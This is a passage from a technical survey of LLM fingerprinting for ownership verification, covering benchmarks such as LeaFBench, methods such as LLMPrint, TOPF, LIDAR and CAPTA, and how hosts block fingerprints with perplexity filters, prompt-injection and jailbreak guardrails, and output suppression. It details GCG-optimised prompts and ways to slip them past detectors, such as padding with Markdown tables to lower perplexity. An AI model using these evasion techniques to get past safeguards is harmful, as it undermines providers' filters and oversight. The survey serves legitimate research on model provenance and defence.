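A base model has learned only to continue text, and instruction tuning then teaches it to answer requests. LeaFBench tests both versions as the source, and the text-only methods do much worse with the base version. Averaged over the source models, TRAP's AUC is 0.84 for instruction-tuned sources and 0.59 for base sources. The AUC of Model Equality Testing falls from 0.78 to 0.54, and that of LLMmap falls from 0.74 to 0.51, which is about as good as guessing. With the Gemma base model as the source, LLMmap scored 0.257, so unrelated models usually looked more like the source than its real derivatives did. Whether the source was a base or instruction-tuned model made no difference to HuRef and hardly any to PDF.

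Shao and colleagues attribute the gap to base models' more random answers. The benchmark probably widens it, because all 84 runtime instances run an instruction-tuned model. An owner who fingerprints the base version is therefore mostly comparing free-running text with chat replies.

TRAP also did badly on a base model in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*. It identified 60% of the post-trained derivatives of the Llama 3 8B base model but also wrongly flagged 50% of unrelated models. The paper's own method, LLMPrint, identified 94% of those derivatives from text alone with no false positives, so a text-only test can work even when the source is a base model.

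### Decoding, system prompts and retrieval

On LeaFBench, runtime changes weaken text-only methods less than changes to the weights do. Model Equality Testing has an AUC of 0.725 on plain instruction-tuned suspects and 0.728 across the three sampling settings, which range from always choosing the top token to a temperature of 1.2, but only 0.505 on fine-tuned suspects. TRAP's AUC doesn't fall under the sampling settings, but it drops from 0.757 to 0.619 after fine-tuning and to 0.697 with retrieval, in which the host's software looks up documents and adds them to the prompt.

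Embedded fingerprints can react quite differently to temperature. *The Shape of Ownership* compares six of them on three instruction-tuned models. Varying the temperature between 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 changed almost none of the verdicts, although Chain & Hash lost more than half its matches on one model at 1.0. The only scheme that failed was the green-token watermark limited to a single subject. On Llama 3.2 3B, it failed at 0.4 and when the model always chose its top token, but passed at 0.7 and 1.0. Testing only at low temperatures, on the assumption that they favour the owner, would have missed those passes.

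System prompts did much more harm to one scheme, Perinucleus. The paper tried four prompts, which, judging by their labels, tell the model to acknowledge the request, give reasons, advertise something or think step by step. The 1,024 Perinucleus fingerprints failed in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, whereas Chain & Hash passed all 12. A model told to acknowledge the request first will probably not begin with the Perinucleus answer. The demanding threshold of 39% matches also contributes to the failures. LeaFBench's system prompts lowered the AUC of its text-only methods by at most 0.07, so an owner can learn little from the claim "robust to system prompts" without seeing the prompts.

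LeaFBench also applies its runtime changes one at a time, and only to the official instruction-tuned models. It does not test combinations that a commercial host might well run, such as a fine-tuned and quantised model with a long system prompt and retrieval. Small losses from each change may add up, or one change may remove a condition that the fingerprint needs to survive another.

### LeaFBench's adversarial condition

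LeaFBench includes two deliberate manipulations. One rewrites queries with a half-billion-parameter model, and the other adds random noise with a variance of 0.1 to the logits, the scores that a model turns into token probabilities. Pooled across both, the AUC is 0.767 for TRAP, 0.710 for Model Equality Testing, 0.670 for LLMmap and 0.603 for SEF. None of these is more than 0.03 below the same method's result on plain instruction-tuned suspects, and TRAP's is slightly higher.

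The noise is weak enough that a confident fingerprint answer would usually survive it. When independent noise of this size is added to two tokens' scores, the gap between them shifts with a standard deviation of √0.2, or about 0.45. If the host always picks the top token, a rival with 61% of that token's probability trails by 0.5 in score and would replace it about 13% of the time. A rival with 14% of the probability trails by 2, or more than four standard deviations, and would almost never replace it. The pooled figure also doesn't show whether rewriting hurt a method that noise didn't affect.

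For ZeroPrint, Shao, Chen and colleagues report similarities of 0.87 to 0.91 between two original models and their versions under such attacks. They don't give the similarity of unrelated models alongside these figures, so readers can't convert them into a detection rate.

### Whether LeaFBench includes safety-tuned derivatives

No third-party derivative in LeaFBench has a name that indicates extra safety training. The list includes models for medicine, stories, tarot, spelling correction and database queries. Three have "abliterated" or "HalfAbliterated" in their names, a label for models modified to suppress their tendency to refuse. One of the system prompts also tells the model that it is "completely uncensored".

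LeaFBench pairs official chat models, such as Llama 2 7B Chat, with their base versions. Developers gave these chat models safety training but combined it with general instruction tuning, so its separate effect on a fingerprint is unknown. LeaFBench therefore can't support a claim that a fingerprint survives a host's own safety fine-tuning.

### Derivatives found in the wild

*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* tests LLMPrint on derivatives that people download from Hugging Face. The testers ranked repositories by download count and collected 463 post-trained and 230 quantised variants of five models: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen3 8B, a DeepSeek-R1 model with 1.5 billion parameters, and SmolLM2 with 135 million.

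To test which of two words a model prefers, the owner draws 300 pairs from lists of everyday words, such as two animals or two colours. Each prompt reads "Randomly output a word from your vocabulary", followed by 20 filler tokens that the owner optimises with GCG. Let z₁ and z₂ be the model's logits for the two words as the first token of its answer, and d = z₁ − z₂. GCG searches for filler that minimises

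−ln σ(d) + α|d| + β × max(0, ln Σ e^(zₖ) − z₁)

where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)) and the sum covers every other token in the vocabulary. The first term favours the first word, and the second penalises a large gap in either direction. At the paper's setting of α = 0.5, the two terms add up to 0.69 for d = 0, 0.81 for d = 1 and 1.81 for d = −1, so the search aims for a tie. The third term disappears once the first word is at least as probable as all the other tokens combined. In a tie, each of the two words then has a probability of at least one third.

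The owner uses 300 prompts for which the base model gives two words nearly equal probability, because an unrelated model is unlikely to favor the same word consistently across them. The owner records which word the base model favors on each prompt and counts how often the suspect model agrees. If the API returns probabilities, this takes one request per prompt. If it returns only text, the owner sends each prompt 100 times and counts the two words, which takes 30,000 requests. The testers set the threshold for a match at 1.64 standard deviations above the average agreement of 13 unrelated models.

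With token probabilities, LLMPrint identified 438 of the 463 post-trained variants (95%) and 214 of the 230 quantised ones (93%). With text alone, it identified 424 (92%) and 204 (89%). The false positive rate did not exceed 1.5% for any base model. When the API returned only the top 20 probabilities, LLMPrint identified just as many post-trained Llama variants and one fewer of the 24 quantised ones. It also identified 64 of 70 Llama 3 8B merges made by other developers.

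These rates understate how noisy the fingerprint is. Derivatives disagreed with their base model on 40% of the 300 choices on average, while unrelated models disagreed on 86%. Models choosing by coin flip would disagree on about 50%, so something systematic drives the unrelated models' choices.

These rates are far above the 23% to 37% that text-only methods reach on LeaFBench. Much of the difference probably comes from the method, since TRAP and LLMmap also did poorly on the LLMPrint suspects. But the tests differ too, because the main LLMPrint results involve only changes to the weights, while LeaFBench includes 84 runtime instances. The LLMPrint test for Llama 3 8B also used 373 unrelated post-trained models that all descend from the other four base models. If one of those four happened to match Llama, most of its descendants might too, so the low false positive rate is based on fewer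 than 373 independent cases.

#### The missed derivatives

The paper attributes LLMPrint's misses mainly to damage to the suspect models. The Mistral variants that the text-only test missed scored 22 percentage points lower than the base model on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, so few hosts would want to sell them.

This explanation fits the other models less well. The missed DeepSeek variants had lost about 5 points on MMLU and the missed Llama variants 7 points in the text-only test. A developer who specialises a model for one task might accept that loss. The paper gives no matching figures for the derivatives that LLMPrint did identify, so it is unclear whether the missed ones were more damaged. LLMPrint also missed some quantised copies, even though quantisation involves no new training. Quantisation may still change the outcome of near-ties, because a small rounding error can tip them.

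### Model family, size and number of queries

*The Shape of Ownership* compares six schemes under 19 test conditions, which gives 114 verdicts for each model. Verification failed 21 times on Qwen2.5 3B, 13 times on Qwen2.5 7B and 23 times on Llama 3.2 3B. Pruning caused some of the extra failures on the 3B models. CTCC, whose trigger is a relation between turns of a conversation, survived the removal of half the weights on the 7B model but not on either 3B model.

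Different schemes can also work better on different models, even when the models are similar in size. The subject-limited watermark never failed on either Qwen model, but it failed in 7 of the 19 conditions on Llama. Testing only on Qwen would have made it look fully robust to these changes.

Reasoning models pose a further difficulty because they write out long intermediate steps before they answer, and random choices accumulate over a long text. *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures* tests three of them, including OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, at a temperature of 0.6. At a 3% false positive rate, TOPF found 89% to 93% of their derivatives, and LLMmap found 39% to 76%. The paper omits TRAP because its prompt search failed to converge on these models. TRAP's search method, GCG, can work on models like these, since LLMPrint uses it on Qwen3 8B and GPT-OSS-20B. But LLMPrint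 only has to balance two possible first words, whereas TRAP has to force a particular answer.

TOPF doesn't outperform the other methods on every model. It found 54% of the derivatives of Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary chat model, while TRAP found 74%. TOPF found all derivatives of Qwen2.5 7B. Even weight-based results vary with the choice of suspect models. HuRef's AUC was between 0.90 and 0.96 in these tests, compared with 0.994 on LeaFBench.

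The number of queries also affects the results. TOPF identified 69% of the derivatives of Qwen3 8B with three queries and 89% with 20. ZeroPrint's AUC rose from 0.607 to 0.720 when the testers repeated each query 20 times instead of once, because averaging removes some of the randomness. But doubling LLMPrint's repetitions to 200 per prompt raised its false positive rate to 9.3%. An owner who changes the number of queries therefore has to measure the error rates again.

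### Agent wrappers

Many hosts no longer return a model's answer directly. *AgentTrace* (2026) defines a tool-using agent as a model plus its instructions, tools and the software that coordinates them, including parsers and rules for retrying failed calls. A tester may be able to inspect only the effects of the model's tool calls on its surroundings, a setting that *Say Shibboleth* (2026) calls "blind fingerprinting".

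Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Who Is Behind the Harness?* that the wrapper, or harness, changes both what the tester sees and what the model does, because it supplies the context, tools and error messages. A fingerprint query may reach the model inside pages of instructions, and the expected answer may turn into a file edit. Their method, LIDAR, identifies models by their behaviour instead. It gives a coding agent three tasks in two versions each, and records whether the agent checks its edits, how it recovers from a temporary failure, and what it does when a specification contradicts a test. Across 24 models and three coding harnesses, LIDAR picked the right model from the list 91% to 99% of the time, using a separate set of reference behaviour for each harness.

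*CAPTA* (Yan, Huang and Duan, 2026) avoids most of the harness's influence by using multiple-choice questions, because a harness can do little to rephrase a letter or an option. In its scenario, a website identifies the model behind a visiting agent by presenting the questions as a check for bots. When asked for the most iconic African animal, four models all chose the lion. When asked simply to choose an African animal, one always picked the giraffe, one mostly the elephant, one mostly the zebra and one always the lion. With 30 answers, CAPTA identified the right model 99.7% of the time across four agents and seven models, and the same reference data worked for different agents.

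Tool choices can also serve as evidence when a host hides the model's reasoning. *AgentProv* (2026) cites a survey in which 82.8% of commercial agent platforms show tool calls but hide the reasoning, so fingerprints that depend on the reasoning can't be used there.

These accuracies don't apply to ownership tests. LIDAR and CAPTA identify which model is running from a list of known models, and the right answer is usually on the list. An owner who suspects theft is often looking for a retrained derivative that isn't on any list. When Wang and colleagues added unlisted models from the same families, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on listed and unlisted models) was about 80%. They state that a match doesn't establish that two models share the same weights.

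### The settings side by side

The table lists the main settings of six recent methods. All use natural fingerprints except PROSE, the template-based method from *The Shape of Ownership*.

| Method and source | What the suspect must reveal | Models | Queries | Changes or wrappers tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMPrint, *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* | Token probabilities or text | Five of 0.1–8 billion weights, plus 14 and 20 billion | 300, or 30,000 with text only | Post-training, quantisation, merging |
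| ZeroPrint, Shao, Chen and colleagues | Text | LeaFBench, 1.1–14 billion | 200 | LeaFBench's 13 modifications |
| TOPF, *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures* | Text | Six of 7–20 billion, three of them reasoning models | 20 | System prompts, retrieval, paraphrasing, fine-tuning, merging, quantisation |
| PROSE, *The Shape of Ownership* | Text | Three of 3–7 billion | 100 | Decoding, system prompts, rewriting, quantisation, pruning, fine-tuning, distillation |
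| LIDAR, Wang and colleagues | Record of the agent's actions | 24 models | Six task runs | Three coding harnesses |
| CAPTA, Yan and colleagues | Multiple-choice answers | 25 models | 10 to 30 | Four agents, different tasks |

GPT-OSS-20B, with 20 billion weights, is the largest model with real derivatives in any of these tests. LLMPrint identified 93% of the model's post-trained variants from text alone, so there is no sign that the method weakens as models grow to that size. The CAPTA test includes hosted frontier models, but only as models to recognise. Their developers haven't released the weights, so outside testers can't fine-tune them and check whether a fingerprint survives.

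Reinforcement learning after release is another gap. In this kind of training, a model generates answers, receives scores for them, and learns to favour the kinds that score well. The reasoning models in the table had mostly been trained this way, or had learned from a model that had, before anyone took their fingerprints, so they don't show whether a fingerprint survives when a host applies this training later. *AttnDiff* (2026) tests this case on two derivatives of Llama 2 7B trained with the reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO and two trained with DPO. But it compares attention patterns inside the models, which an owner with only API access can't see. LLMPrint's 463 downloads may include models with either kind of training, or with extra safety training, but the paper doesn't report separate results for them.

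## Testing against input detectors and safety guardrails

An input detector inspects each prompt before it reaches the model. If it blocks a fingerprint query, the owner can't tell whether the model carries the fingerprint, even if the fingerprint is intact in the weights. A detector also blocks some ordinary customers' prompts, so a test has to measure how often it blocks each kind of prompt at the same setting.

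### Running the test

The procedure is the same for any detector that gives each prompt a score:

1. Collect prompts from real users and split them into two sets.
2. Run the detector on the user prompts and the fingerprint queries, in the form in which the host's software would receive them.
3. For every possible threshold, calculate what share of the fingerprint queries and what share of the user prompts the detector would block, and plot one against the other.
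4. Choose a threshold on the first set of user prompts. Report both shares at that threshold, using the second set to measure the harm to users.

This gives a curve of true against false positive rates, as for ownership verdicts, but here a "true positive" is a blocked fingerprint query. An AUC near 1 therefore favors the host over the owner. A detector that outputs only yes or no gives a single point instead of a curve.

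The user prompts should resemble the service's real traffic, which includes pasted code, error messages, misspellings and switches between languages that are rare in exam questions. The number of prompts limits how low a false positive rate the tester can claim. If a filter blocks none of 1,000 user prompts, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (the 95% upper confidence bound). On a service with a million prompts a day, that would mean 3,000 wrongly blocked prompts daily.

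### Perplexity filters

Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model, takes little compute because a small model can calculate it in one pass. Prompts optimised with GCG tend to have high perplexity because the search keeps whichever tokens make the target answer more probable, regardless of readability.

Nasery, Contente and colleagues point out that perplexity is the best possible statistic in one idealised case. Suppose the host must decide whether a prompt of n tokens came from a language model or from someone drawing tokens at random from a vocabulary of V tokens. The first explanation gives the prompt a probability of p(x) and the second gives it V⁻ⁿ. The logarithm of the ratio, per token, is

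(1/n) × ln [p(x) / V⁻ⁿ] = ln V − log-perplexity

Ranking prompts of equal length by this ratio is the same as ranking them by perplexity. No other filter that blocks the same share of the model's text blocks more of the random strings. The result doesn't cover fingerprint queries made of real sentences.

The same researchers tested 128 queries from each of three schemes, RoFL, ProFLingo and MergePrint. RoFL optimises the whole query. ProFLingo puts 32 optimised tokens before a common-sense question. MergePrint optimises a query whose answer should survive when the model is merged with another, then trains the owner's model on that query and answer. The researchers computed perplexity with GPT-2 or Llama-3.2-1B and took ordinary prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

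With Llama-3.2-1B as the scorer, the filter could block every query from all three schemes with little or no loss of utility. GPT-2 was nearly as good in most cases, but it blocked only about 90% of the RoFL queries for Qwen-2.5-7B before utility began to drop. A fingerprint that passes a GPT-2 filter may therefore fail against a slightly better scorer.

"Utility" here means accuracy on four benchmarks, which consist mostly of well-formed English questions, so a filter could block every message in Thai without lowering it. The comparison with WildChat is better evidence of what customers would notice, and it showed almost perfect separation between user prompts and RoFL queries. However, RoFL is the easiest of the three schemes to filter because its queries contain no natural text.

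### Queries designed to pass

Log-perplexity is an average, so an owner can lower it by surrounding strange tokens with predictable ones. *SRAF* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does this with Markdown tables, which use vertical bars to separate cells. It splits an optimised string of 64 tokens across the cells. GCG then changes only the cell contents, leaving the bars and headers fixed.

An invented example shows how much this can help. If 64 optimised tokens have an average log-perplexity of 8, their perplexity is about 3,000. Adding 136 predictable tokens with an average of 2 gives

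(64 × 8 + 136 × 2) / 200 = 3.92

and the perplexity of the whole prompt falls to about 50.

Wang and colleagues measured log-perplexity with GPT-2. Most TRAP and ProFLingo prompts scored between 7 and 10, while the scores of SRAF prompts largely overlapped with those of natural prompts. The researchers compared these distributions but did not test a filter. They set no threshold, used no real user traffic, and relied on the weaker of the two scorers in the RoFL test. An adaptive test would also score short stretches of each prompt separately, because the cells still contain gibberish.

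A host can also defeat such a query by altering it. When the testers deleted 5% of the characters at random, the success rate of the strongest SRAF configuration fell from 98% to 26%, and at 10% it fell to zero. Few customers would accept having characters deleted from their prompts, but the result suggests that optimised prompts stop working after even slight rewriting.

#### Natural and nested triggers

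Some schemes avoid gibberish. *KinGuard* (2026) teaches a model the content of a set of narratives and checks whether the suspect model's answers are close in meaning to that content. *ForgetMark* (2026) trains a model to forget chosen content, and reports the lowest mean perplexity among the schemes it compares, whether GPT-2 or Llama 3 Instruct is the scorer.

*DNF* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses nested triggers, which need two conditions at once. In one version, the prompt must be written as code and contain a specially renamed variable, such as `fp_D98904`. In the other, it must be in Shakespearean English and contain certain word substitutions. Either condition alone should produce an ordinary answer. The table combines the mean perplexities from *DNF* with those from *KinGuard*.

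| Fingerprint query | Scored by Mistral | Scored by Llama 3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| ProFLingo | – | 11,249 |
| Instructional Fingerprinting | 410 | 1,048 |
| DNF, Shakespearean version | 104 | 276 |
| Chain & Hash | 38 | 86 |
| DNF, code version | 13 | 39 |
| KinGuard | – | 15 |

The same queries have two to three times higher perplexity with Llama 3 than with Mistral, so a perplexity from one paper can't be compared with a threshold from another unless both used the same scorer. The averages also don't show the spread. A set of triggers with a mean perplexity of 39 could include a few at 500, which a filter would catch.

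Xu and colleagues describe the Shakespearean version's perplexity as acceptable, but it is about three times that of the plain questions in Chain & Hash. They didn't run a filter on either version, so it is unknown how many customers a host would have to block to stop either one. The Shakespearean version held up better after fine-tuning on one of two datasets, so an owner may have to choose between lower perplexity and better resistance to fine-tuning. A host might not need perplexity to detect the code version. If every trigger uses a variable name like the one in the paper's example, a text search for "fp_" would find them.

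Natural wording carries a different risk, that customers may set off the fingerprint by accident. *Construction-Driven Injection* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which this happened roughly 60% of the time when a natural-language trigger came at the end of a sentence. The customer would then get the fingerprint answer, and the host might notice it.

#### Code-mixed triggers

Cui and colleagues try to avoid both problems by mixing languages. They start with a sentence in one of 12 languages, including Bengali, Polish and Thai, then replace some noun phrases with equivalents from other languages and borrow grammar from a second language. The words are all real, but a customer is unlikely to type them in that combination.

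The new triggers had a mean perplexity of 96 and a maximum of 102, while prompts from the Alpaca instruction dataset averaged 89. Older code-mixed triggers averaged 104, natural-language triggers 153 and garbled ones 1,302. Perplexity was measured with the model itself before it was fingerprinted. A filter that blocked the new triggers on perplexity alone would probably block many ordinary prompts too.

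A host could instead use a language identifier, a small program that guesses which language a text is in. Cui and colleagues tested two, fastText and CLD3, and counted a query as flagged if the identifier labelled it as mixed or as not in the expected language. On average, the identifiers flagged 37.4% of the bare code-mixed triggers, but only 4.1% of those placed inside an ordinary question in the main language, close to the 3.1% for natural questions.

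This test assumes that the host accepts questions in all 12 languages. A service with only English-speaking customers could reject all other languages with almost no effect on those customers, and would then block every one of the test's queries. The tester should therefore repeat the measurement with the language mix of the suspect service.

### Safety and topic guardrails

Commercial services often run guardrails, which are filters that reject unsafe or irrelevant requests. *AdaptPrint* compares how four methods for identifying models fare against three guardrails. Prompt Guard checks for prompt injection, which is text that tries to override a model's instructions. The other two are from OpenAI Guardrails, and one checks for jailbreaks while the other checks for questions outside the service's subject.

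The table gives the number of queries that each guardrail rejected.

| Method | Prompt Guard | Jailbreak detector | Off-topic detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 3 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 133 of 144 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0 of 25 | 0 of 25 | 399 of 450 |
| ZeroPrint | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 112 of 180 |
| AdaptPrint | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 3 of 54 |

LLMmap fails the first two checks because its eight fixed questions include prompt injections and questions about safety. Models presumably respond differently to such questions, which would make the questions useful for identification, but the questions also resemble attacks. If a service ran both detectors, LLMmap would have between one and four questions left, depending on how many questions both detectors reject.

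The off-topic totals are larger because the testers checked each query against 18 services, such as a pet-care assistant and a museum guide. Model Equality Testing uses text from Wikipedia, and the detector rejected 89% of its queries. The detector rejected fewer of ZeroPrint's code-completion queries (62%), probably because six of the 18 services deal with programming or software. AdaptPrint has another language model write new queries for each service's subject, and the detector rejected 6% of those.

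The zeros in the table don't rule out rejections, because the samples are small. With no rejections in ten queries, the true rejection rate could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence, and with none in 48 it could be as high as 6%. The AdaptPrint row also counts only the opening questions, not the follow-up questions the method bases on the service's first answer. A check for harmful content in the outputs flagged about 1% of the replies to AdaptPrint, mostly from medical and fitness services.

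The comparison doesn't include rejection rates for ordinary customers, so it can't show how much the guardrails would disrupt the host's service. It also reports rejections but not how often each method identifies the right model using only the queries that remain.

Not every owner can use AdaptPrint's solution. An owner who planted 16 fixed question-and-answer pairs before releasing a model can't write new ones to suit a tax-advice service later found to be running a copy. Spreading the pairs over many subjects would help a few pass the input detector. If a scheme works with any new question but only in one subject area, a service on another subject may reject all of the questions.

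### LLMPrint and the queries that get through

*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* tests LLMPrint's 300 prompts for Llama 3 8B against two detectors. DataSentinel, a Mistral model fine-tuned to detect prompt injection, let through 285 (95.0%). A perplexity filter that uses GPT-2 for scoring let through 242 (80.7%).

The owner then compared models using only the prompts that had passed. With text alone, LLMPrint identified 94.4% of the 90 post-trained derivatives both without a detector and after DataSentinel. After the perplexity filter, it identified 92.2%, or two fewer models. It identified 83.3% of the quantised derivatives in all three cases, and there were no false positives.

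On its own, the 92.2% says little about how well LLMPrint withstands filters. It is a detection rate given that some queries passed, and it could be just as high if the filter had blocked far more of them. For a scheme that looks for a fixed answer, the fingerprint success rate is

share of queries that pass × share of passing queries that match

Evaluations have to report the pass rate together with the detection rate. If only one of 16 queries passes and it matches, the success rate among passing queries is 100%, but the overall rate is 6%. LLMPrint still works well after losing 58 prompts because it pools evidence from the remaining 242. With only ten prompts left, its estimate of how often two models agree would be about five times as noisy.

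The owner also has to recognise which queries the host blocked. LLMPrint's text-only test counts how often each of two words appears and records a preference for the first if the counts are equal. A refused prompt produces neither word, so both counts are zero. Because the prompts are designed to favour the first word, an owner who applied this rule to refusals would probably count most of them as matches. Discarding refused prompts avoids this error, but a host could hide its refusals by returning a random word instead.

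The testers set the perplexity threshold to accept 99.9% of 1,000 exam-style questions from MMLU, so it depends on the one or two questions with the highest perplexity. Real prompts are messier than exam questions, so the same filter would probably block more than 0.1% of customers' prompts. If the host relaxed the threshold to avoid losing customers, more fingerprint prompts would pass too. Scoring perplexity with a stronger model than GPT-2 could let fewer through. The testers report no false positive rate for DataSentinel on ordinary prompts.

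Neither detector uses what a host could learn from the paper. Every LLMPrint prompt begins with the same request for a random word, which few customers would make. A host could block all 300 prompts by searching for that sentence, unless the owner had changed the wording. The text-only version also repeats each prompt 100 times, so a host could look for strange prompts that arrive repeatedly.

### What filtering costs the host

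Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day and 16 of them are fingerprint queries. A filter catches all 16 but also blocks 1% of ordinary prompts. It then blocks about 10,000 customers' prompts, and fingerprint queries make up

16 / (16 + 10,000) = 0.16%

of everything it blocks. The filter has a true positive rate of 100%, yet more than 99.8% of its alarms are false. A lower false positive rate changes the picture considerably:

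| Ordinary prompts blocked | Customers' prompts blocked per day | Fingerprint queries among blocked prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.16% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1.6% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 14% |

The host doesn't need to know which of the blocked prompts came from the owner. It only has to decide whether blocking customers' prompts would hurt it more than being identified. For a paid service that competes on reliability, refusing one prompt in a hundred would be a serious defect. A host that expects a lawsuit if the owner identifies the model might accept that refusal rate, at least for a while.

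The harm from false positives also depends on which prompts the filter blocks. If most false positives are accidental keystrokes, hardly anyone will complain, but if they are messages in Thai or pasted error logs, the filter makes the service useless for certain customers. An average false-positive rate of 1% doesn't distinguish these cases, so a tester can report false positives separately for each language and type of prompt. A host that already runs the same filter against jailbreaks can use it to block fingerprints without adding false positives.

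Instead of refusing suspicious prompts, the host could send them to a weaker public model and return its answers. Customers whose prompts were wrongly flagged would get a worse reply rather than an error message, which makes a 1% false positive rate much easier to accept. The owner would see an ordinary answer that doesn't match the fingerprint, so the block would be harder to notice.

Another way to reduce the harm is to judge accounts instead of single prompts. If each ordinary prompt independently has a 1% chance of being flagged, a customer who sends 20 prompts has a 0.1% chance of three or more flags. An owner who sends 16 strange queries from one account would reach three almost at once. In practice the flags wouldn't be independent, since someone who writes in an unusual style does so every time. The owner can avoid this by spreading queries over many accounts, so a test should state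 how many accounts it used.

#### Raising the price

An owner can also choose signals that are common in ordinary traffic, so that blocking them hurts the host. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) applies this idea to a related problem, tracing AI agents to the people who run them. The tracer secretly selects some properties from a public list, and an interaction counts as marked if it has at least m of the selected properties. To be sure of blocking every marked interaction, an adversary who doesn't know the selection must block every interaction that has at least m properties from the whole list.

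Suppose the list has 40 properties, each of which appears independently in 10% of ordinary interactions. The secret selection has eight, and m is four. Four or more of the 40 appear by chance in 58% of ordinary interactions, so the adversary would have to block that share of ordinary traffic. Four or more of the secret eight appear by chance in only 0.5%, so the tracer's own test stays fairly selective. These figures assume independence. *Who Owns This Agent?* notes that the frequency of each property doesn't determine how often they occur together, so a tester has to measure that on real traffic.

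Sending more queries is the simpler remedy, but the number needed can become very large. *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (2026) examines queries that check whether a provider has tampered with a model by looking for changes in its answers. The paper's filter blocks 1.20% of genuine inputs, and a tester needs 221 of these inputs to see ten changed answers with 95% probability. Specially designed queries are meant to save effort, but the filter catches most of them, so the tester needs between 2,589 and 151,400, depending on the scheme. That is at least 11 times as many as with genuine inputs.

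If a filter blocks 99% of fingerprint queries and every query that passes gives a match, a model's owner needs 100 queries per match on average. If the queries share a template, however, the filter may block them all. A detector trained on one fingerprinting scheme may also miss queries from another. In *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, a detector trained on MiSentry queries was so poor at catching PublicCheck queries that they kept their advantage over genuine inputs.

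## Testing against output detection and suppression

A fingerprint query that gets past every input filter still has to produce the expected answer, and the host can inspect or change that answer before the owner sees it. An output detector checks the text or token probabilities for signs of a fingerprint response. Suppression changes how the host's software picks words to prevent that response. Neither requires the host to retrain the model or to know which customer is the owner.

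### Why a memorised answer stands out

Schemes with fixed answers repeat the same pairs many times in training. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2025) reproduced two such schemes for comparison, with 25 passes over the Instructional Fingerprinting data and 40 over the Perinucleus data. This repetition drives the probability of the expected answer towards 1. On an ordinary open question, a model rarely gives any first word such a high probability, because many openings would do. An owner who sees only text can't see these probabilities, but the host's software calculates them for every token.

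The owner's matching rule is another weakness because it requires one particular word. A customer who asks about the thorns on a plant will accept any correct sentence, so a small change of wording can break the match while barely affecting the customer.

A detector that uses only the text finds less. Gloaguen and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to classify whether a query or a reply looked like part of a fingerprint test. It detected both the queries and the replies of Instructional Fingerprinting, but it missed all the Perinucleus queries and flagged relatively few of the Perinucleus replies. Its false positive rate on ordinary text was below 3%, which could mean up to 30,000 wrongly flagged replies in a million.

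A host can also look for memorised answers before any query arrives by giving the model an almost empty prompt and checking what it writes, a method called token forcing. *ForgetMark* reports detection rates of 100% for Instructional Fingerprinting and 50% for Chain & Hash. But the testers knew which answers to look for, while a host would have to find them in a large amount of ordinary text. That is easier when all the fingerprints share one answer or when the model contains thousands of fingerprints. Nasery, Contente and colleagues counted words in the output of a model with 4,096 Perinucleus fingerprints and found that it used some of the secret answers unusually often. These words stood out even more when the counts were compared with those of another model.

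### How suppression works

Nasery and colleagues tested three kinds of suppression. The simplest, SuppressTop-k, blocks the most probable tokens at the start of the reply, but variants or later repeats of the secret answer can still appear.

SuppressNeighbor treats the most probable first tokens as a guess at the secret answer. It blocks those tokens and similar ones for a longer stretch of the reply. The guess is wrong if the secret word comes late in the reply, as in "The hero of the novel is ...".

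SuppressLookahead handles answers that appear late in a reply by having the model draft several replies with different openings. A memorised name tends to appear in all of them. SuppressLookahead collects the words that recur with high probability, removes common words and words from the question, and makes the rest less likely in the real reply.

Any of these suppression methods would damage ordinary replies if the host applied it to every prompt. For example, SuppressLookahead detects words that recur across drafts, and every draft of an answer about the capital of France will contain "Paris". Nasery and colleagues therefore add a check so that the software intervenes only when the model's confidence in a token is abnormally high.

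Suppose suppression spoils one in ten of the replies it touches. If it touches every reply, it spoils 10 in 100. If the confidence check lets it act on only 20 of 100 ordinary replies, it spoils two, while nearly all the memorised answers still trigger it. For Implicit Fingerprint, which uses long, natural-sounding answers, the check restored most of the utility lost to suppression. The benefit will be smaller on a service that mostly answers short factual questions, because a good model is correctly confident in many of those answers. A tester can measure this directly by reporting how often the check fires on ordinary traffic.

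### Results for five embedded schemes

Nasery and colleagues planted 16 or 128 fingerprints in instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with about one or eight billion weights. The table gives the results they highlight for five schemes, with the confidence check on by default.

| Scheme | Fingerprints | Matching rule | Evasion rate | Utility lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain & Hash | 128 | Substring | 95% | Under 6% |
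| Perinucleus | 16 | Substring | 100% | Under 5% |
| Implicit Fingerprint | 16 | Substring | 100% | About 5% |
| Implicit Fingerprint | 16 | ROUGE-L above 0.9 | 100% | Under 10% |
| FPEdit | 16 | Substring | About 90% | About 10% |
| EditMF, one query | 16 | Keyword | 100% | Minimal |
| EditMF, four paraphrases | 16 | Keyword in any reply | About 95% on Qwen, 70% on Llama | Minimal |

Chain & Hash pairs an unusual question with a randomly chosen word. Its training surrounds the question with random tokens, which seems to help the model produce the word later in its response after suppression has removed it from the start. But the word's probability is abnormally high each time it reappears, so the confidence check catches most of these later occurrences too.

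For Perinucleus, removing the top candidates at the first position defeated the prefix rule, but the secret word often appeared later in the reply, so defeating the substring rule required suppression over several positions. Suppression had to continue even longer for Implicit Fingerprint, because its answers are whole sentences and parts of them remained in the altered replies.

FPEdit and EditMF use knowledge editing, which changes selected weights to insert a particular association instead of training on examples. An FPEdit query might be "ML CONFERENCE" with the answer "NeurIPS". EditMF invents an author, a novel and its protagonist, and asks who the protagonist is. Models edited with FPEdit were less certain of the secret answer than models fingerprinted by training, so the confidence check missed the answer more often and the host had to give up more utility. SuppressLookahead worked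 well against EditMF, while SuppressNeighbor worked poorly.

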